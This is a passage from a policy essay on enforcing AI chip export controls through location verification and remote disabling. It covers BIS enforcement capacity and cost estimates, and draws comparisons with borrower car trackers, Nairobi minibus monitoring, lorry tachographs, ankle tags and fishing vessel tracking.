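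*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes a minimal version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. It estimates that existing chips could support this within a year if they can verify their firmware, block older versions from being reinstalled and store data securely without power. Public documents suggest that Nvidia's H100 can do all three.

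Disabling a chip remotely is the only response that could directly affect an openly adversarial holder, since it needs no help from the country where the chip is. But that holder also has the most money and time to attack the mechanism, so a design that works against a small reseller might fail against a state. Mistakes would also do much more harm. In the earlier invented example, about two thirds of the chips silent on a given day belonged to honest operators, and a rule that disabled silent chips at once would disable all of those chips.

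Supporters of chips that can be disabled after an alert reasonably argue that these chips could be sold to customers who can't buy any at present. Critics object to anyone having the power to disable them, and the June text of the Chip Security Act does not direct the Commerce Department to require this feature. There is little basis for shutting down a data centre because of a location system's alerts until someone publishes the system's error rate in ordinary use.

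### How much BIS can follow up

Most of these responses depend on BIS, which already has more leads than it can easily handle. Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS finds diversion through trade and licensing records, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and overseas visits. Feldgoise said the goal is to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, since preventing all smuggling would be impossible.

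BIS's resources are growing from a low base. Congress raised its 2026 budget by 23% and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The administration has asked for $450 million for 2027. Avellar judges that even this would not close the gap, in part because the agency's technology is out of date. Its inspectors therefore can't visit every site routinely. A location system would be much more useful to them if it pointed to a few dozen suspicious consignments than if it produced thousands of weak alerts, which might make matters worse. AI Frontiers argues that such early signals could let BIS act sooner and choose its targets better.

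### What location checks would cost

Published estimates are far apart, mostly because they count different things.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS, 2024 | Under $1 million in total | Setting up a software-only system and maintaining it for several years |
| Avellar, 2026 | Under $1 million once, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year | Firmware development, then a network of landmark servers |
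| CSET, 2026 | "Feasible but non-trivial" | Deploying location verification; a separate model compares diverted chips found per dollar |

Brass and Aarne's 2024 figure for IAPS covers only a modest system with at most several dozen landmark servers. Avellar's yearly range assumes a network of 100 to 500 servers at $25,000 each a year. Over five years, that network would cost between $12.5 million and $62.5 million, plus the firmware. The higher figure is only 2.5% of the value of the servers that one company bought in the Super Micro case.

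Neither dollar figure includes the cost of following up on alerts. In a hypothetical example, if a system flagged 300 sites in a year and each visit cost $20,000, inspections would add $6 million, about as much as the servers cost. BIS or auditors would pay most of that, while the chipmakers could easily afford the technology.

CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, estimating the cost of each method and the number of diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. This strongly supports using timed replies as the first check, at least within the range of assumptions the researchers chose. But the simulations counted only detections. An inspector who finds replicas in place of servers has evidence for a prosecutor, whereas after a slow reply someone usually still has to go and look.

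### Whether it is worth having

Overall, CSET judges that location verification would improve enforcement by producing leads and adding to smugglers' costs, but that significant shortcomings limit its net value. This seems about right. The added costs raise *C* in the smuggler's formula even when nobody goes to jail, but neither the added costs nor the leads are the same as recovering a chip.

R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) is more sceptical. Mark Dalton argues in it that advocates have shown that tracking is feasible but not that it is worth its risks. CSET's preferred design would put the signing function in firmware, which is more secure than ordinary software and, unlike new hardware, can be added to chips already in use. Dalton objects that this design would open a network path into the protected part of the chip, and that the 39 to 500 landmark servers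 in CSET's estimate would themselves be targets.

The protected area already produces signed statements for distant parties to check, so the first objection, that such a path would defeat the area's purpose, is overstated. New code there would still need careful review. Dalton's point that smugglers could choose places where the distance estimates are ambiguous is harder to answer, and is a reason to keep inspections alongside the pings.

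### Access that no location check would catch

A Chinese company can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it, by renting time on it over the internet. The chip passes every check because it has the right device key and always replies from the right place. McGuire calls this a major loophole in the earlier rules. The November rule, which *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes as long-awaited, closes much of the loophole by prohibiting Chinese customers from renting large quantities of chips they could not buy.

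Enforcing that prohibition takes different evidence, because a verifier has to know who the cloud company's customers are, who owns them and how much computing each one uses. Avellar proposes audits of the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers, and rates their likely effectiveness as medium. The Megaspeed case shows why the two problems need separate checks. Megaspeed had a large customer commitment from the Chinese technology group Alibaba, so its chips could have served a Chinese company even if they never left Southeast Asia.

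Some researchers cited by the Institute for Security and Technology estimated that the H200 policy would allow licensed sales of just under a million of those chips to Chinese buyers. A location check would correctly place the chips in China but would not show whether the permitted buyer was using them.

Other chips are outside the system. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than two million chips made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, according to CSIS. An American rule on exported Nvidia chips would not have covered them. The November rule also restores restrictions meant to stop Chinese shell companies from ordering AI chips from TSMC and Samsung. No such rule can cover chips that China makes for itself, though until recently these were a limited substitute. Of 22 notable AI models developed wholly in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to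 CNAS.

How much these gaps matter depends on how much of China's computing power comes from smuggling, which nobody knows precisely. The research group Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about 3% of the world's stock of computing power. At the upper end of its range, they would have supplied most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025, so location checks would address its main source. If the true figure is much lower, rented and domestic chips matter more, and catching every smuggler might not greatly change what Chinese companies can do.

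## Trackers held by the people they monitor

Nobody has yet run location checks on a large group of data-centre operators who would rather avoid them. But lenders, employers, courts and fisheries authorities have long tracked people who hold the tracker, know about it and may want it to fail. Their experience is a closer guide to exported AI chips than the recovery of stolen cars is, though some of the evidence comes from businesses that sell or use the trackers.

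### Borrowers' cars

Many American car lenders that serve people with poor credit fit a *starter interrupt device* to the car before handing it over. Atta Krah (2016), in the *Iowa Law Review*, describes lenders that make the device a condition of the loan. After a missed payment, the lender can use it to stop the car from starting. Versions with GPS also send the lender the car's location, which makes repossession easier. The hardware is much like a stolen-vehicle tracker, but the roles match those in the chip case. The borrower, who owns the car subject to the lender's claim, is both the holder and the monitored party, and the lender is the verifier.

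Weil's *Auto Controllers* traces starter interrupts to the late 1990s, when borrowers typed in a code after each payment to keep the car running. The inventor estimated in 1999 that 15,000 to 20,000 were in use. In the mid-2000s, manufacturers added GPS and a wireless connection, so a lender could find or disable a car at any time. One manufacturer, PassTime, had sold 1.5 million of the newer devices by 2013. Weil later put the number of drivers with starter interrupts at more than two million.

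A borrower who stops paying might keep the car by interfering with the tracker. Lenders try to remove that advantage through their contracts. In a Carvant disclosure form (2010), the borrower accepts that altering, disconnecting or removing the device counts as a default, so someone who had made every payment could still lose the car. A loan contract in the files of NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, allows the lender to use any tracking device to find the car after a default.

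Lenders also receive tamper alerts. Advantage GPS's *Tamper-Proof Device* (2018), a sales page, promises instant notification so that a lender can act before losing track of the car. It says some borrowers tamper out of fear or desperation rather than dishonesty. An industry source interviewed in Auto Remarketing's *Pushing for Money, Not Just Metal* said that tampering happens, but not very often, and that a lender can set the device to disable the starter when it does. He gave no rate, and people who sell such devices have a reason to understate the problem.

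There are better figures on whether borrowers repay. F&I and Showroom's *NABD Payment Assurance Study Released* (2009) reports that Ken Shilson, an accountant and the founder of a dealers' association, compared 83,000 loans on cars with either kind of device to loans on cars without one.

| | No device | GPS tracker | Starter interrupt with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans that ended in default | 29.4% | 27.0% | 28% |
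| Gross loss, as a share of the money paid off | 34.69% | 31.74% | 39.23% |
| Net loss, after recoveries | 25.63% | 20.18% | 24.20% |

With GPS trackers, defaults were only about 8% lower, but net losses were about 21% lower. Lenders' recoveries, mostly from repossessing and reselling cars, are the difference between gross and net loss. They rose from 9.06 points without a device to 11.56 with GPS. That 2.5-point increase accounts for nearly half of the 5.45-point reduction in net losses. A chip verifier cannot count on this part of the reduction, because it will rarely get a diverted chip back.

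The rest of the improvement might carry over. Shilson attributes it to a "psychological deterrent", since the lender tells customers about the tracker and they realise they can't simply walk away from the loan. But the trackers weren't assigned at random, and dealers that used GPS may also have chosen their customers more carefully or chased late payments harder. The effect of the trackers could therefore be smaller than the difference shown in the table.

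Lenders' mistakes have harmed borrowers. In 2012, T. Candice Smith was driving on a Las Vegas freeway when her car shut off and the steering froze. A device from her lender was chirping inside the dashboard. The lender said the device could only prevent a car from starting, and Weil thinks an engine stall or a faulty installation might explain what happened. The lender disabled the car at least four more times and took Smith to court for missed payments. Investigations later showed that the lender had received her payments but failed to credit them to her account, so it was disabling her car based on wrong records. An out-of-date entry in a chip registry could cause similar injustice if a failed check automatically led to a penalty.

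Regulators have since limited what lenders may do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Supervisory Highlights* (2022) reports that examiners found unfair or deceptive practices in the handling of car loans, including the use of devices that interfered with driving. Nevada's 2017 law, one of the strictest in the country, requires the borrower's written consent, proof of proper installation, and deletion of location data after 180 days. A lender has to wait until a payment is 30 days late before disabling a car, may never disable a moving one, and has to provide emergency restarts. A law that let someone disable AI chips would need similar protections, especially the waiting period and the emergency restart.

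Weil's deeper objection is that the devices encourage lenders to make loans that borrowers can't afford. In a 2012 survey of 1,300 dealers, nearly 70% believed that the devices let them sell more expensive cars with less risk. Similarly, if officials overestimated how well location checks worked, they might approve chip buyers they would otherwise have refused, and diversion could rise even though every chip had a tracker.

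### Nairobi's minibuses

The best evidence on how people behave when someone starts reading a tracker's reports comes from Kenya. Privately owned minibuses called *matatus* are the main form of public transport in Nairobi. An owner hires a driver by the day and sets a revenue target. The driver hands over that amount in the evening and keeps the rest. The owner pays for repairs, so the driver has reason to take rough shortcuts around traffic jams.

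For *Monitoring in Target Contracts* (2021), Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer fitted trackers to 255 minibuses, each belonging to someone who owned only one. They let 126 owners, chosen at random, see the data in a phone app for six months, while the other 129 saw none. The app showed the minibus's current and past locations, how far and how long it had run, and when the driver had sped or braked sharply. The researchers told every driver about the tracker, but not whether the owner would see its reports. Most drivers already knew of such devices because they are used to recover stolen vehicles. The hardware came from CalAmp, which used to own LoJack's American business.

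Every minibus had a tracker, so the experiment measures the effect of giving the tracker's reports to owners, who had a reason to use them. By the sixth month, drivers whose owners had the app were working almost an hour and a half longer each day, an increase of about 10%. They also stayed about 400 metres closer to their licensed routes on average, and daily repair costs fell by about $2, or 46%. Owners' profits rose by about 12% in the fourth and fifth months, though the estimate for the sixth was smaller and not statistically significant. *Monitoring in Small Firms* (Kelley, Lane and Schönholzer, 2024), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, also reports more effort, less risk-taking and higher profits.

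The trackers also recorded dangerous driving, but Kelley explains in *Bad incentives put the brakes on firm growth* that it did not decrease until the researchers paid some drivers about $6 a day for driving safely. Speeding alerts then fell by 33% and sharp braking by 17%. Owners had used the reports to reduce their own repair bills, and speeding cost them little. A chipmaker that received location alerts might likewise focus mostly on those that affected its business.

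The researchers fitted the trackers where drivers could not easily reach them, to prevent tampering. Their analysis of distance and working hours includes 254 of the 255 minibuses, so almost all the trackers produced at least some data. This figure doesn't show how often trackers stopped reporting for a day or two, or why.

Drivers had a good reason to leave the trackers alone. Kelley and colleagues estimate that the job, counting its expected future value, was worth about $442 more to a driver than the next best work. Monitoring reduced that by about $31, mainly because drivers had to work harder, and earned the owner about $41. A monitored driver therefore still had roughly $411 to lose.

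Some drivers may have benefited. In a survey six months after the experiment, 96% of respondents said they preferred driving with the tracker. Only 60% of those surveyed replied, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Still, many drivers told the researchers that owners trusted them more, which made the job less stressful. An honest chip operator suspected because of its location might value a tracker for the same reason.

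### Lorry tachographs

A tachograph records how long a lorry driver has driven and rested. EU law requires one in most heavy lorries, because tired drivers cause accidents and firms that ignore the limits on driving time can undercut those that obey them. The haulage firm and the driver hold the device, and both may benefit from a false record, since the firm gets more deliveries out of each lorry and the driver may get home sooner or earn more.

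Approved workshops install the tachograph, seal its connections and inspect it every two years. The seals reveal tampering only when someone examines them. Newer models also compare the readings from the lorry's motion sensor with satellite positions and record an event when the two conflict, for example when the sensor indicates that the lorry is parked while the satellite positions move along a motorway. The latest generation can check that a positioning signal comes from Galileo, the European satellite system, which makes it harder to falsify both sources so that they agree.

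Newer tachographs can also radio a short summary to roadside officers, including any recent power cut, sensor fault or attempted security breach. Officers use it to decide which lorries to stop. EU law forbids automatic fines based on the summary, so an officer has to stop the lorry and examine the evidence. National authorities set the penalties, and a haulage firm that commits serious tachograph fraud can lose its licence to operate. Chip alerts could sensibly be used in the same way, to direct inspections rather than to decide guilt.

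Roadside checks can't easily show how common manipulation is. Officers pick out lorries that look suspicious, so the share they catch overstates the problem among all lorries, but they probably miss the most skilful manipulation. Figures from chip inspections would have both faults unless BIS also inspected some sites at random.

A lorry has to use public roads, where an officer can stop it without asking the firm for access. But a chip can stay in a private building throughout its working life, so its verifier needs either the operator's permission to enter or help from the local authorities.

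### Ankle tags

Courts and probation services use ankle tags to check that people on bail, serving community sentences or on early release stay at home at certain hours or keep away from certain places. The wearer has the tag day and night, and tampering with it might let them go out unnoticed or disappear. Because the tag can't be hidden from the wearer, the system relies on alarms and sanctions to deter tampering.

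A sensor in the tag's strap raises an alarm if the wearer opens or cuts the strap. Curfew tags also have to stay within range of a unit in the wearer's home. Wearers have to charge GPS tags frequently, often every day, and the authorities can treat a flat battery as a breach. Charging is therefore part of the sentence or the bail conditions, and a wearer who neglects it can't simply blame the equipment for the lost signal. A duty on chip operators to keep their network open to location checks would work similarly.

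Tags also raise alerts when the wearer has done nothing wrong. Buildings block satellite signals, straps wear out, and a position estimate can drift across the boundary of a forbidden area. Monitoring staff often phone the wearer first. Depending on the scheme and the breach, the wearer may get a warning, go back to court or return to prison. Too many false alerts can make staff slower to respond when someone has really absconded, and wearers may lose sleep or work over equipment faults.

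A low rate of recorded breaches is weak evidence of compliance, because it could mean that wearers obey the rules or that nobody follows up the alerts. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how many alerts there were, how quickly staff checked them and what they found. A researcher would need the same information to judge a chip-tracking service.

The authorities know who is wearing a tag, usually have a home address, and can send the police, an advantage that no chip verifier has. A tag does little to physically prevent escape, and it no longer shows where the wearer is once they have left it behind. Tagging works mainly because most wearers prefer finishing their sentence at home to going to prison.

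### Fishing vessels

Fishing vessels often carry two kinds of tracker. The official kind, a *vessel monitoring system*, regularly sends the vessel's position by satellite to the fisheries authorities. Many countries require it on larger vessels as a condition of the licence, and the authorities generally keep the reports confidential. A captain who wants to fish in a closed area or in another country's waters might gain if the tracker fails.

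Official systems need a rule for broken equipment, because sea water and unreliable power damage electronics. Under the EU's detailed rules of 2011, a failed tracking unit was not an offence, but the captain had to send the vessel's position by other means every four hours. After returning to port, the vessel could not normally sail again until the unit was working. Regulators could treat a broken chip-location system similarly, accepting other evidence for a short time and holding back new deliveries until the operator had repaired it.

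The second kind of tracker is the Automatic Identification System, or AIS, a transponder that broadcasts a vessel's identity and position by radio. *Hotspots of Unseen Fishing Vessels Illuminate Areas of Concern*, by the research organisation Global Fishing Watch, explains that the designers of AIS wanted to help vessels avoid collisions, not to police them. Satellites can pick up the broadcasts, so researchers and competitors can follow the vessels too. Global Fishing Watch has used the broadcasts to map fishing since 2012.

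Anyone can receive a ship's AIS signal, so a crew may have an honest reason to switch it off, such as keeping rivals from following them to a good fishing ground. Reports that go only to the authorities don't create this problem, which is an argument for keeping chip-location data confidential.

*Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch et al., 2022) presents the first global dataset of suspected deliberate AIS disabling in commercial fisheries. Gaps in the signal also occur when satellites miss broadcasts, so the researchers had to distinguish disabling from poor reception. They estimate that disabling hid up to 6% of vessel activity, or more than 4.9 million hours. According to UC Santa Cruz (2022), where Welch works, some of the disabling may be legitimate, while some appears intended to conceal illegal activity.

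This method can find only vessels that had been broadcasting, and many others never appear in AIS data. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo et al., 2024) used satellite images of the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 to detect them. It found that 72–76% of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, with much of that fishing around South Asia, Southeast Asia and Africa. Public tracking also missed 21–30% of transport and energy vessel activity.

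The images came from two European satellite systems, Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2, according to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024). Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works at night and through cloud, while Sentinel-2 takes optical images. Global Fishing Watch's *Mapping Human Activity at Sea From Space* says the project analysed two petabytes of imagery. In outline, the check has three steps:

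1. A deep-learning model, trained to recognise vessels, finds them in an image and estimates what kind they are.
2. The researchers compare each vessel's position with the AIS broadcasts from the same area at the same time.
3. If no broadcast matches, they count the vessel as missing from public tracking.

The check is independent because it needs nothing from the crew. A captain can switch off a transponder, but the vessel still shows up on radar. Paolo told Mongabay that the team already suspected its AIS maps were missing much of the activity, but did not know how much or where. However, an image doesn't normally reveal a vessel's name or owner, and a satellite passes over a given place only occasionally.

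A vessel missing from public tracking is not necessarily fishing illegally. Many vessels are not required to carry AIS, and some of those missing from it may be reporting to their own government through an official unit. The 72–76% therefore measures only how much the public system misses.

The 6% and the 72–76% come from different methods and partly different waters, so they can only be combined roughly. Of 100 industrial fishing vessels, about 26 would appear in AIS data and 74 would not. If disabling hides 6% of the activity of the 26, the loss is equivalent to about one and a half vessels. Someone who looked only for transponders that stopped transmitting would therefore miss nearly all of the gap. A chip verifier could make the same mistake by watching for interrupted reports and ignoring chips that had never joined the system.

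Satellite images could not fill that gap for chips. They may show a large data centre, and its cooling equipment may give some idea of its size, but they can't show which processors are inside or who bought them. To find chips that aren't on any list, BIS still depends on intelligence, trade records and tip-offs.

### Four conditions

In all of these systems, the holder can interfere with the tracker. As with smuggling, interference is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the loss from discovery multiplied by the probability of discovery. A Nairobi driver who would lose $411 if dismissed, and who has a one-in-five chance of dismissal, would need to gain more than about $82 from interfering. Four conditions help keep the expected loss high.

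The holder needs *a duty to report*, because without one nobody can tell a violation from an ordinary gap. There also needs to be *a penalty for silence*. If the holder can avoid punishment by switching the tracker off, even a severe penalty for the hidden conduct will deter few people. An *independent check* catches holders whose trackers send false reports and may find those who have no tracker. Finally, the holder needs *something to lose*. Otherwise the expected loss is close to zero, however good the detection is.

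| | Duty to report | Penalty for silence | Independent check | What the holder stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower's car | Loan contract | Default and repossession | Limited, but missed payments prompt a search | The car |
| Nairobi minibus | Informal | At the owner's discretion | Owner's observers on the route, repair bills | A job worth about $411 more than the alternative |
| Lorry tachograph | EU law | Fines, possible loss of licence | Roadside checks, workshop inspections | The right to operate |
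| Ankle tag | Court order or release terms | Up to prison | Calls and visits | Liberty |
| Official fishing monitor | Licence rules | Extra reporting, then no sailing | Patrols and port inspections | The fishing licence |
| Public AIS | Only for some vessels | Often weak | Satellite images | Often little |
| Exported AI chip | If Congress passes a suitable law | Undecided | Partial: timed replies and inspections | Future supplies, for buyers who want them |

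Public AIS has the best independent check in the table, yet most industrial fishing vessels do not appear in its data. A check can reveal that a tracker is missing, but the authorities cannot punish a crew that had no duty to carry one.

An exported chip would meet the first condition only if the final law or the terms of sale required regular reports, which the June text of the Chip Security Act does not guarantee. The text also sets no penalty for failing to report. That could be reasonable at first, since many chips would be offline for legitimate reasons, but missed reports should at least have some consequence, such as a pause in deliveries until the operator explains them.

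It would partly meet the third condition, because timed replies work only on chips that answer, and inspections work only where someone lets inspectors in.

Whether a buyer has something to lose by diverting chips depends more on the buyer than on the technology. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company could make $50 million by diverting chips and expects $200 million of profit from future deliveries. A one-in-four chance of losing that supply would cancel the gain. A front company with assets of $1 million and no plans to order again would divert the chips even if it were certain to be caught, unless its managers feared arrest. The exporter could change this by asking unfamiliar buyers for a deposit and returning it once the chips had reported from the declared site for a year or two. A deposit would also burden honest small companies, so it would make most sense for large orders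 from firms without a record.

### Whether it all depends on jurisdiction

Critics could object that these systems work because the verifier, or a government on its side, can act against the holder. A lender can send someone to collect the car, a court can order an arrest, and an officer can pull a lorry over. BIS cannot do any of this in China and would need local help to do it in Malaysia. If the tracker only helps authorities who already have power over the holder, its success at home shows little about how it would work abroad.

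The Kenyan experiment is the best evidence against the strong form of this objection. The owner and driver lived under the same laws, but courts played almost no part in their agreement. Kelley and colleagues model it as a contract that lasts only while both sides find it worth keeping, because neither can rely on legal enforcement. The owner's main sanction was to hire another driver the next day. A chip seller can similarly refuse the next order from a customer in any country.

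But refusing future business is a weaker and slower sanction for a chip supplier than for a minibus owner. A dismissed driver no longer has the minibus, whereas an operator whose supplier cuts it off keeps the chips it has already received. The owner can also respond within a day, while a chip customer may not need another delivery for a year.

Governments can enforce rules on foreign lorries and fishing vessels that need to use their roads or ports. Foreign lorries must follow tachograph rules when they drive in the EU, and an international agreement applies similar rules in many neighbouring countries. Under a 2009 treaty, countries can refuse port access to foreign vessels they have good reason to suspect of illegal fishing. Chips rarely move once an operator has installed them, so the verifier's leverage has to come from whatever the operator still needs from outside, such as new hardware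 or repairs.

Governments could also provide the missing jurisdiction. If Malaysia required location reports by law and inspected sites that failed to report, an operator there would face a local authority with the power to enter the building. The tachograph agreement works roughly this way, with each country checking the lorries on its own roads. Malaysia might agree in return for easier access to chips, although it would have to pay for inspections and would lose some business from companies that wanted to avoid them.

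The objection therefore applies to only some chip holders. An established cloud company in a cooperative country could lose future supplies and face local inspectors, so it is fairly similar to a haulage firm. A front company with a single order has much less to lose, and its managers may be hard to arrest. Once chips are in China, the verifier has no cooperative local authority to turn to, and the holder usually does not expect to buy more from the same seller. Such a holder is more like a tag wearer who has already left the country.
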